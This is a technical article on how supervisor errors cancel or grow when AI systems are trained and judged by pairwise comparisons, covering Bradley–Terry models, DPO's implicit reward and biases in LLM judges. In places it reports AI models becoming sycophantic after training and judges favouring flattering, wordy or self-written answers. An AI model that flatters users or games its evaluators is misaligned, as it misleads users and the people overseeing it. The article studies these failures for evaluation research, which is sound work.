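# Supervisor errors under differencing: what cancels and what is amplified

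## What it means to supervise by differences

Developers often train and test AI systems on comparisons. They show a rater two answers and ask which is better, or they measure a model before and after training and study the change. Both methods subtract one judgment from another, which removes some mistakes but not others.

Suppose a rater marks answers out of ten and gives every answer two points too many. An answer worth 5 gets a 7, and an answer worth 6 gets an 8. Both marks are too high, but the rater still ranks the answers correctly, because adding two points to each leaves the difference between them unchanged. Suppose another rater likes long answers and adds two points only to those over a page. If the answer worth 5 runs to two pages and the answer worth 6 is a single paragraph, they get a 7 and a 6. This rater scores the longer answer too high and also ranks it above the better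 one, because only the longer answer got the extra points.

Both raters are plausible. Specialists in educational testing call the first trait severity, or leniency when the marks run high, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that grade essays. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the second trait, a preference for longer text, in both human evaluators and language models acting as judges.

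### Four kinds of error

A *supervisor* is whatever supplies the training or evaluation signal. It can be a human rater, a language model acting as judge, a reward model (a network that predicts raters' preferences as a number) or a weaker model whose outputs teach a stronger one. The mark that a supervisor gives to an answer A splits into four parts:

mark(A) = quality(A) + c + d(A) + e(A)

Most of this sum is old. In 1978 Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, took up the theory of paired comparisons that the psychologist Louis Thurstone had set out in the 1920s. Thurstone had treated everything apart from quality as one lump of error. Andrich split the lump into a term for the judge and a term for the single judgment, and showed that the judge's term vanishes when the judge compares two things. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*,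 writes the subtraction out for examiners who compare scripts from different exam boards. With the extra term d included, it reads:

mark(A) − mark(B) = quality(A) − quality(B) + d(A) − d(B) + e(A) − e(B)

The term c cancels in the difference. It stands for *shared error*, an error of the same size on both sides of a comparison, such as that of a rater who adds two points to every score. A real rater's harshness may well vary from answer to answer, and then only the constant part of it belongs in c.

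The term d stands for a systematic error that depends on the answer. When d(A) and d(B) differ, the comparison contains a *one-sided error*, which is a systematic error that is larger for one answer than for the other. The rater who likes length makes one when comparing a long answer with a short one. When both answers are long, the same rater adds the same two points to each, and the error is shared. Whether an error is one-sided therefore depends on the pair as well as the rater. Andrich recognized that a judge could have a particular taste for a particular object, but set this possibility aside as less likely for test items. It is hard to set aside for answers from a language model, since they differ in length, tone and flattery, and raters have feelings about all of these.

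*Noise*, the term e, is random error that averages to zero over many judgments. A rater who skims one paragraph when tired, and so marks that answer a little low, adds noise. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) describes the usual model, in which an observed score is a stable but unknowable true score plus a random error. A rater's mood can act as either noise or shared error. Thurstone, quoted by Andrich, observed that a person in a generous mood sees a little more excellence in both handwriting specimens being compared. Such moods average out over a year, like noise, but within one comparison they raise both scores together and count as shared error.

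The fourth kind of error is in the model rather than the supervisor. An *alignment-step error* is an unintended change that alignment training makes to a model, so it is present after training and absent before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless one. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced part of the cause to training for a "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to such metaphors. The inflated reward was a one-sided error in the supervisor, because it favoured answers with creatures over answers without them, and the resulting habit was an alignment-step error in the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more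 eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and fuelling anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release.

### Where the subtraction happens

The most common difference is between two answers to one prompt. A rater marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, and together they form a preference pair. Kinnear and colleagues give the standard reason for comparing answers, which is that people read an absolute scale differently, so one person's 7 is another's 5. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, make the same point about marking students' work. Judges need only see the difference between two pieces and share criteria with one another, wherever they would place either piece on a scale of quality.

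A developer can also subtract one model from another. Usually these are the same model before and after an alignment step, the *before model* (which many papers call the reference model) and the *after model*. The subtraction removes what the two have in common and leaves what the alignment step changed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), for instance, uses the difference between the two versions of a small model to produce training answers for a larger one.

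Finally, an evaluator can subtract one change from another, typically the change in a control group from the change in a treated group. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, do something similar in a study of language models that judge medical answers. For each answer, they take the average rank given by outside judges and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. They then measure how this gap changes when the judges see four turns of a conversation instead of two. The change in the gap equals the change in the outside judges' average rank minus the change in the rank given by the answer's writer, so the outside judges serve as the control.

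### From choices to rewards

Raters in the first of these settings produce choices, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x,y), a single number for how good the answer is, and it makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

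The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, two units 88%, and three units 95%. The reward difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so we can recover it from the raters' choices. If raters prefer A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and A leads by log 3, or about 1.1. Thurstone's version used the normal curve instead of the logistic, but Andrich notes that the two curves, suitably rescaled, always differ by less than 0.01.

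The formula applies to both raters from the opening if we measure their extra points in units of reward. Adding two units to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Adding one unit for length makes raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, and no one can tell from the choices alone that the unit came from length rather than merit. Developers fit a reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, so they will fit the length bonus too.

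### Log-probabilities

Comparing two models requires a measure of how likely each one is to give a particular answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. This product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

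Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the before model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The answer's probability is 0.01 and its log-probability is about −4.61. The after model gives the same tokens 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the answer's probability is 0.02 and its log-probability is about −3.91. The difference, 0.69, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and all of it comes from the second token, the only one whose probability changed.

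### Reward with a penalty for leaving the before model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to align language models, uses the reward to change the model. Left alone, the training would push the model towards whatever scores highest, including odd text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the before model. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, training looks for the after model that maximises

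average of r(x,y) − β · average of log(after(y|x) / before(y|x))

where both averages run over answers that the after model itself writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution, and the argument is short. Maximising the expression is the same as minimising the average of log(after/before) − r/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives log[after / (before · exp(r/β))]. The quantity in the denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all answers need not add up to 1, but dividing it by their sum makes it one. The correction for that division depends on the prompt alone, so the after model cannot affect it. What is left is the divergence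 between the after model and the rescaled denominator, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical. Hence

after(y|x) = before(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

or, without the rescaling, after(y|x) is proportional to before(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prompt and y is one possible answer to it.
- before(y|x) and after(y|x) are the probabilities that the two models give to y when the prompt is x.
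- r(x,y) is the reward, with any errors the supervisor has put into it.
- β is the penalty strength. A small β makes movement cheap and allows large changes.
- exp is the exponential function, so a higher reward multiplies an answer's probability.
- Z(x) is the sum of before(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers to x, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The before model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544, so Z is 1.344 and B's probability rises to about 0.40. With the same rewards, B's probability rises to 0.65 when β = 0.5 and exceeds 0.999 when β = 0.1.

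Some papers use β for the inverse quantity. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), for example, uses exp(β·r), so a large β there means large changes. The solution describes an idealised training run that can set the probability of every answer freely. Practical algorithms approximate this solution when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model, as Shapira and colleagues point out.

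### The implicit reward

Taking logarithms of the solution and multiplying by β turns it around, so that the reward stands alone:

r(x,y) = β · log(after(y|x) / before(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. Anyone with access to both models' log-probabilities can compute it without a reward model. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the implicit reward is about −0.30 for A and 0.70 for B, while the true rewards were 0 and 1. Both implicit rewards are too low by log Z, about 0.30. The gap between them is still exactly 1, because log Z depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this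 method through the same rearrangement.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* describes the implicit reward as an unbiased approximation of the explicit one. The algebra supports a narrower claim. At the exact optimum, the implicit reward equals the reward used in training, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and that reward already includes any bonus the supervisor gives for length or for mentioning creatures. Away from the optimum, the implicit reward equals the reward for which the after model *would* be optimal. If β · log(after/before) is put back into the solution as the reward, the before model cancels, Z equals 1, and the result is the after model. (The before model must give every answer a nonzero probability.) So the implicit reward contains every change between the two models, intended or not. If an alignment step doubled the probability of an answer that mentions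 a goblin, that answer's implicit reward is β · log 2, whatever the developers meant to reward.

### The coefficient of an error

These tools let us state precisely how large a supervisor error is after we take a difference and use it. We write the final quantity, such as a choice between answers, a log-probability in the new model or an estimate of a treatment's effect, as its correct value plus k times the original error. The error cancels if k is 0, keeps its full size if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1. For noise, which has no fixed direction, k applies to its typical size, the standard deviation.

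A rater who adds two points to every answer has k = 1 when scoring and k = 0 when choosing between answers. A bonus for length has k = 1 in both roles when a long answer is compared with a short one. How the difference is used matters as much as how it is taken. In the penalised solution, the log-odds of one answer against another shift by the reward difference divided by β, so one unit of reward for length shifts them by one unit when β is 1 and by ten when β is 0.1.

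## Errors that both sides share, and when they cancel

The shared error c from the opening sum can have several sources, and they do not all cancel in the same comparisons. It therefore helps to split the mark further. When rater j scores answer y to prompt x, we can write

score = quality(x,y) + rater(j) + prompt(x) + rater×prompt(j,x) + answer(x,y) + rater×answer(j,x,y) + noise

The terms with a × are interactions, errors that come from one particular combination of factors. Suppose the same rater scores two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and we subtract one score from the other.

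| Term | Example | What is left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| quality | how good the answer really is | the true gap between A and B |
| rater | this rater gives everything two extra points | nothing |
| prompt | all raters mark generously on poetry | nothing |
| rater×prompt | this rater is soft on questions about chess | nothing |
| answer | all raters overrate a confident tone | the gap, unless A and B sound equally confident |
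| rater×answer | this rater alone dislikes bullet points | the gap, unless both use them equally |
| noise | the rater skims a paragraph | the noise of both scores |

The rater, prompt and rater×prompt terms do not depend on the answer, so they always cancel in this design.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) splits 350,000 judgments by language models in nearly the same way, but uses the system that wrote the answer in place of the single answer. Its formula for the error in comparing two systems has no judge, prompt or judge×prompt terms, only noise and terms that involve the system. In any such analysis, scores alone cannot separate quality from the answer term, because both are the same for every rater. A bonus that all judges give to a confident tone therefore cannot be distinguished from quality.

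The rater term is often large. Sunkavalli had twelve language models grade the same Portuguese essays and found that their average severity differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000, although their correlations with human marks were similar (0.47 to 0.56). A grader's severity cancels if the same grader marks both essays, but if the grader changes in between, the full difference in severity between the two graders remains. All five changes of model version that Sunkavalli tested shifted the marks, by up to 133 points. A school that switched versions between years could therefore see marks fall by 133 points even if the essays were equally good. The judges in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, also differ in leniency, by up to 1.10 logits (the log-odds units of the Bradley–Terry model), which is about a third of the full range of ability among the models.

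### Two exact cases

As the previous section noted, adding the same amount to every reward leaves Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. The amount can also differ from rater to rater. If rater j adds c(j), the probability of choosing A is

σ([r(x,A) + c(j)] − [r(x,B) + c(j)]) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

Nobody has to estimate any rater's c(j), which was useful to British exam boards. Bramley describes their older method, ratification, in which examiners kept their own board's standard in mind and judged whether another board's scripts were above, at or below it. When the boards switched to asking examiners which of two scripts was better, these private standards no longer affected the results.

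Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, relies on the same subtraction to remove the prompt's term, β · log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 answers of just twenty tokens, so nobody can compute this sum directly. DPO avoids the need to. With each reward written as the implicit reward plus β · log Z(x), the difference inside the Bradley–Terry formula is

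r(x,A) − r(x,B) = β · log(after(A|x) / before(A|x)) + β · log Z(x) − β · log(after(B|x) / before(B|x)) − β · log Z(x)

The two copies of β · log Z(x) cancel. What remains contains only log-probabilities that the two models can supply. Training then looks for the after model that makes the raters' recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average over all preference pairs of

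loss = −log σ(β · log(after(chosen|x) / before(chosen|x)) − β · log(after(rejected|x) / before(rejected|x)))

At the start the two models are identical, so the gap inside σ is 0 and each pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. When the chosen answer's implicit reward is one unit higher than the rejected answer's, the loss is 0.31. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, in proportion to the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a lead of one unit, and 0.05 at a lead of three.

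Log Z cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. In the earlier example, with two possible answers, rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, and β = 1, the before model gave B a probability of 0.2, and B's implicit reward was 0.70. If a second prompt has the same rewards but the before model already gives B a probability of 0.8, then Z is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2.718 = 2.37, log Z is 0.86, and B's implicit reward is only 0.14, even though the two B answers are equally good. Ranking answers across prompts by implicit reward therefore ranks them partly by log Z.

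### The price of losing the constant

Subtraction removes the prompt's constant, whether or not it is wanted. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model. So if one reward function gives every answer to some prompt five units more than another does, no number of preference pairs can distinguish them. DPO in effect picks the equivalent reward function for which Z(x) equals 1.

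The number of lost constants depends on what the raters compare. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), raters can compare any two sequences of behaviour, so their choice probabilities determine the total reward of every sequence up to a single constant. Raters of language models usually compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. Public leaderboards have one unknown constant for the whole table. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on the French site compar:IA, sets the average model's rating to 1000 and notes that this is only a reference point. A 400-point gap means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning, but if every model became worse by the same amount, no rating would change.

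The constant does not affect the idealised optimum, but it does affect some training algorithms. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that DPO makes identical updates for equivalent rewards and that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this work, does not. PPO trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, and a shift in the rewards changes that network's updates. Rafailov and colleagues add that an uncorrected constant can make the training signal very noisy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two algorithms in which a prompt's constant cancels. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, and GRPO normalises rewards within such a group.

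To decide whether an answer is good enough to send to a user, a developer needs a measure of its absolute quality, which preference pairs alone don't provide. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding information about single answers, which it calls anchors, to the preference pairs.

### Three conditions for cancellation

In both exact cases, the error is additive and equal on both sides, and it acts on a linear scale. Real marks can violate any of these conditions.

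If a rater multiplies every mark by 1.5, answers worth 4 and 6 get 6 and 9, and the gap between them grows from 2 to 3. The order is still right, but the difference has the same proportional error as the marks. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which models clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare, allows for this by giving each annotator an offset and a slope that describes how strongly they separate the options. A lead of one unit of reward produces a choice probability of 73% with a slope of 1 and 88% with a slope of 2.

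Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the penalised solution as dividing β by that constant, because the solution depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward in the two-answer example raises B's final probability from 0.40 to 0.65, just as halving β did.

A multiplier that both sides share cancels when we subtract logarithms. The true marks of 4 and 6 have the same ratio, 1.5, as the inflated marks of 6 and 9, so the difference between their logs is also the same. DPO depends on this too, since Z(x) divides the probabilities and becomes an additive constant only after we take logs. The usual form of GRPO instead removes a multiplier by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

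**An error that is larger on one side.** *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) includes enough data to test whether judges are equally lenient to both sides of a comparison. Five language models answered the 80 two-turn questions in the conversational benchmark MT-Bench, and each model scored all five models' answers from 1 to 10. If each judge's leniency added a constant amount to every score, all five judges would report the same gap between any two models. The following figures come from subtracting the average scores each judge gave.

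| Judge | Score for Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | −0.47 | 2.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 0.17 | 2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 0.19 | 2.69 |

The judges' errors mostly cancel when Gemini is compared with GPT. Four judges whose scores for Gemini differ by almost two points agree on its lead over GPT to within a tenth of a point, which is inside the margin of error. GPT-5.2, which was scoring its own answers, is the exception. The judges disagree widely when Gemini is compared with Qwen. Llama is 0.30 points more lenient than Claude towards Gemini's answers and 2.40 points more lenient towards Qwen's. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the 0.30 common to both and leaves an error of 2.10.

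A judge's constant leniency cannot change how it ranks the models, yet the five judges put three different models first. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because the top three models are close, but the gaps for Qwen are much too large to be chance. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five judgments per question, the model in first place differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of resampled trials, compared with 51% when a single judge did all the scoring.

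**A capped scale can keep shared leniency from cancelling.** Suppose a rater adds two points to every answer on a scale capped at 10. An answer worth 7 gets 9, but an answer worth 9 gets 10 instead of 11, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1. Answers worth 8 and 9 would both get 10, and their difference would vanish. Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers an average of 9.88, which left very little room to score better answers higher.

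A middle category can also distort a scale. In ratification, examiners could declare two standards equal, and they differed in how large a gap they still counted as equal. Bramley notes the complaint that a wide enough middle category virtually guarantees that no differences between boards will appear. A forced choice avoids both the cap and the middle category.

Anand's results suggest that these distortions matter a good deal. When judges scored single answers on a generic scale from 0 to 5, their disagreements about particular systems were about as large as the real differences between systems. When four judges instead compared systems with a fixed baseline, in both orders, the variance from these disagreements fell to about a seventieth of the variance between systems. Much of the earlier disagreement was probably about how to use the scale, not which system was better. The comparison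 covered only 11 systems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Pairwise judging also introduced a one-sided error, a preference for the answer shown first.

### Shared by raters or shared by answers

An error that every rater makes, which people often call "shared", is different from an error that falls equally on both answers, and the two have different remedies.

| | Equal for both answers | Larger for one answer |
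|---|---|---|
| **Differs from rater to rater** | comparison removes it | averaging over many raters removes it, if the errors centre on zero |
| **Common to all raters** | comparison removes it, averaging does not | neither removes it |

The error in the bottom right corner is the dangerous one, and the usual quality checks do not detect it. Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and obtained a rank order with a reliability of 0.97. This shows that the judges agreed closely, but the reliability would have been just as high if they had all overrated neat paragraphs. Asking one judge many times does not help either. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls to a language model made its marks more stable but no more accurate. A panel of different models is better, though Zhu and colleagues point out that a bias shared by the whole panel remains in its average.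 Panels may also be less varied than they look. Among the open-weight judges that Anand tested, disagreement between model families was about twice as large as disagreement within them.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose one way that many human raters might acquire the same bias. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading disturbing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but no measured effects. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the authors say direct evidence about preference ranking is limited.

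Suppose strain affects a fraction f of raters' judgments and raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ in those cases. The overall probability then rises by f · δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even choice shifts by 3 points, from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the fitted reward difference. More raters working under the same conditions would not reduce this shift.

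Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it makes the average shift harder to measure without changing it. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average shift is still 3 points, but the data are only as informative as ratings from about 48 independent raters.

Strain on raters biases preference data only if it favours one kind of answer. If it made them harsher towards every answer by the same amount on the reward scale, comparing two answers would cancel the effect, however many raters were affected. So to show a bias, an audit has to find that raters' choices change, not only that raters are tired or unhappy.

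### When both answers are wrong

Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Both answers wrongly say that it is, but answer A explains this clearly and answer B rambles. The rater also believes the myth, and so overrates each answer by three points. These errors cancel in the comparison, and the rater correctly chooses A as the better answer. The error has k = 0 by the measure of the previous section. The trained model will keep repeating the myth, perhaps more clearly than before.

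A better-informed rater, such as an astronomer, would also choose A, because the falsehood makes both answers worse by the same amount. The preference pair therefore contains no information about the Moon.

The mathematics of the optimal model gives the same result. Shapira and colleagues show that when training changes how often a model behaves in some way, the size of the change is proportional to p · (1 − p), where p is the before model's probability of behaving that way. They conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is hard to train into agreeing with a user's mistake. The same factor makes a confidently wrong model hard to correct. If every answer the before model can give repeats the myth, then p = 1 and the change is zero for any reward and any β. In real training, changing one answer's probability can affect others, but nothing in the pair pushes the model towards the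 truth.

Now suppose the before model gives the true answer 1% of the time. If we sample two answers at random, both are false in 98% of pairs, and only about 2% of pairs contain one true and one false answer. Those few pairs can change the model a lot if the raters know the truth. A reward of one unit for being right raises the probability of the true answer from 1% to 2.7% when β is 1, and to over 99% when β is 0.1. If the raters believe the myth, their preferences on the same pairs train the model to avoid the true answer.

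Some evaluations let raters report a fault that both sides have. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, lets raters choose "Both Good" or "Both Bad" as well as either system. These options record information that a forced choice hides, but a model fitted only to differences loses it, because both options count as a gap of about zero. Correcting a myth that both answers repeat requires either judging each answer on its own or putting a true answer in the pair. With a true answer in the pair, the two answers no longer share the mistake, and the result depends on which one the rater believes.

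## Errors that favour one answer over the other

A false belief is only one reason for a rater to favour the worse answer. Human raters and language-model judges may also reward length, a confident tone or flattery beyond anything these add to an answer's quality. Let f(A) be the amount of such a feature in answer A, and let w be the bonus that a judge gives for each unit of it. The systematic error in the mark is then d(A) = w · f(A), and a comparison of A with B contains the error

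d(A) − d(B) = w · (f(A) − f(B))

The error depends only on how much the two answers differ in the feature, so it cancels when they match. Suppose a judge adds half a unit of reward for every hundred words. If two equally good answers have 600 and 200 words, the longer one scores two units higher, and the judge will choose it 88% of the time.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gives an example in which the feature is the language of the answer. The scores of judges and reward models shift considerably between languages, but both answers in a pair are in the same language, so most of the shift cancels. One Qwen judge scored the better chat answer at least as high as the worse one in 93.0% of English pairs, 91.0% of Russian pairs and 93.6% of Italian pairs. The cancellation was sometimes less complete, as with one reward model whose accuracy on safety questions was 93% in English and 85%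 in Italian.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested the opposite case, where the answers had equal content but different styles. GPT-4o mini chose the more elaborate answer every time, and the answer with Markdown formatting every time. It penalised obvious filler, so its bias was towards apparent substance more than length.

### Telling a bonus from merit

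An evaluator might hope to estimate w from the judge's choices and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot supply the estimate. Suppose we raise the assumed quality of every answer by δ · f and lower the assumed bonus from w to w − δ. The difference inside the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

quality(A) − quality(B) + δ · (f(A) − f(B)) + (w − δ) · (f(A) − f(B))

The δ terms cancel, so δ does not affect the probability of any choice. In 48 sets of answers that language models had compared, every value of w within one unit of the estimate fitted the data equally well. Using 26 times as many comparisons did not narrow this range.

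Any correction therefore rests on an assumption, usually that the feature is unrelated to quality. When the assumption is false, the correction makes the judgments worse. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tend to be better. When Xu and colleagues corrected for length there, the share of the best summaries they could identify fell from 52% to 43%. Human labels can replace the assumption. Xu and colleagues also fitted a correction for length and formatting to human verdicts, which raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one set of adversarial pairs.

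They also found a way to measure w without knowing anyone's verdict on quality, by presenting the same content at two lengths. The quality terms then cancel, leaving w times the difference in elaboration, plus any preference for the first or second position. Subtraction is usually meant to remove such errors and keep the quality.

### Two scores or one choice

So far w has been a fixed trait of the judge. It may also depend on how the evaluator obtains the difference. One method is to have the judge score each answer separately and subtract the scores. The judge never sees B while scoring A, so B cannot influence A's score. The other method is to show both answers and ask which is better. Seeing them together can change what the judge pays attention to, and we can write the resulting preference for A, in log-odds, as

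a · (quality(A) − quality(B)) + w · (f(A) − f(B)) + p

Here a measures how strongly the judge responds to quality, and p is a bonus for appearing first, which is negative if A appears second. Leaving p aside, the ratio w/a determines how much quality one unit of the feature can outweigh. If the side-by-side view doubles both a and w, the judge becomes more decisive but still trades quality against the feature at the same rate. If w grows by a larger factor than a, the view makes the bias worse.

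Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with three distractors, features that should not affect the verdict. They had a language model rewrite answers to be more assertive, more prolix (wordier and more complex) or more sycophantic, and told it to leave every factual claim unchanged, including the false ones. Four open-weight models served as judges, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. In the side-by-side condition, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the results. In the separate condition, each judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers computed the score as an average of those numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

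In the first experiment, each judge compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The researchers then added a distractor to the losing answer and ran the comparison again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they saw the answers side by side, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately. All three distractors worked about equally well, and the two large models were no less affected on average than the two small ones. Some of the switches may reflect other changes made in the rewriting, since MT-Bench includes weak answers from old models that a newer model could easily polish. But those changes would affect both conditions, so they do not explain why the side-by-side rate is about four times higher.

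The second experiment used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program could check. Both answers to each prompt followed all three, and the judges were instructed to consider nothing else, so a tie was the correct verdict.

| Judge | Ties side by side | Ties with separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
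| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

When the judges compared two answers side by side, they could have declared a tie but almost never did. With no difference in quality between the answers, they chose based on style or position.

### Are separate scores robust or just coarse?

A judge that gave every answer a 5 would be useless, but it would do extremely well in both experiments because it would never switch its preference and would tie on every pair of equal answers. Rounding removes small differences in quality along with small errors. Tripathi and colleagues counted only identical scores as ties, and probability-weighted averages should rarely be identical, so the tie rates suggest that rounding played some part.

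Their third experiment partly answers this objection. They compared an answer that followed all the instructions with an assertive one that broke some of them. Separate scores identified the better answer about as often as without the assertive tone, but side-by-side accuracy dropped sharply when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. So the separate scores did reflect quality, at least when the faults were obvious.

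The objection has more force for subtler differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs twice, once by scoring each answer separately and once by comparing the two side by side. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and its scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, compared with 3.9% for side-by-side judging. Separate scores captured 21.1% of the possible improvement over random choice, and side-by-side judging captured 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the side-by-side verdict was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally.

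The reference labels are a proxy for quality, and if they have the same biases as the judge, some of the apparent advantage comes from those biases. The advantage also disappeared in a stricter test in which the judge had to find the best of four answers by comparing every pair.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate the two explanations because it tests both adversarial and ordinary pairs. It uses 319 adversarial pairs from the benchmark LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks good but does not do what the user asked, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The figures are percentages of verdicts that match the human one.

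| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, side by side | Ordinary, separate | Ordinary, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35 | 36.05 | 51.55 | 60.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.05 | 68.03 | 61.72 | 67.20 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 | 77.74 | 54.64 | 67.90 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 | 85.89 | 52.29 | 69.41 |

Separate scoring did better in the adversarial columns because appearances misled the judges less. Coarse scores cannot explain the result. The researchers weighted the scores by probability, so ties should have been rare, and a tie would not have helped because one answer was always better. The advantage of separate scoring shrinks quickly as the judges improve, from 52 of the 319 pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo to six for GPT-4o.

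Coarseness probably does matter in the ordinary columns, where the judges gave plain whole-number scores, which often tie. The researchers repeated the comparison with weighted scores on 358 other pairs, which had no ties in the human labels, and side-by-side judging still did better for all four judges. For GPT-4o, it led by 93.85% to 90.22%, a much smaller gap than the 17 points on MT-Bench. Ties probably account for a good part of those 17 points, but we cannot say exactly how much because the pairs are different.

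These results fit the formula above if side-by-side judging raises both a and w. In an adversarial pair, the researchers chose the worse answer for its superficial appeal, so quality and style favour different answers and a larger w makes the judge more likely to err. Quality and style conflict less often in ordinary pairs, and the judge benefits from seeing small differences in quality.

### Reviewing each answer before comparing

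Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations for 100 wrong side-by-side verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the fault in the answer it chose but gave that fault too little weight.

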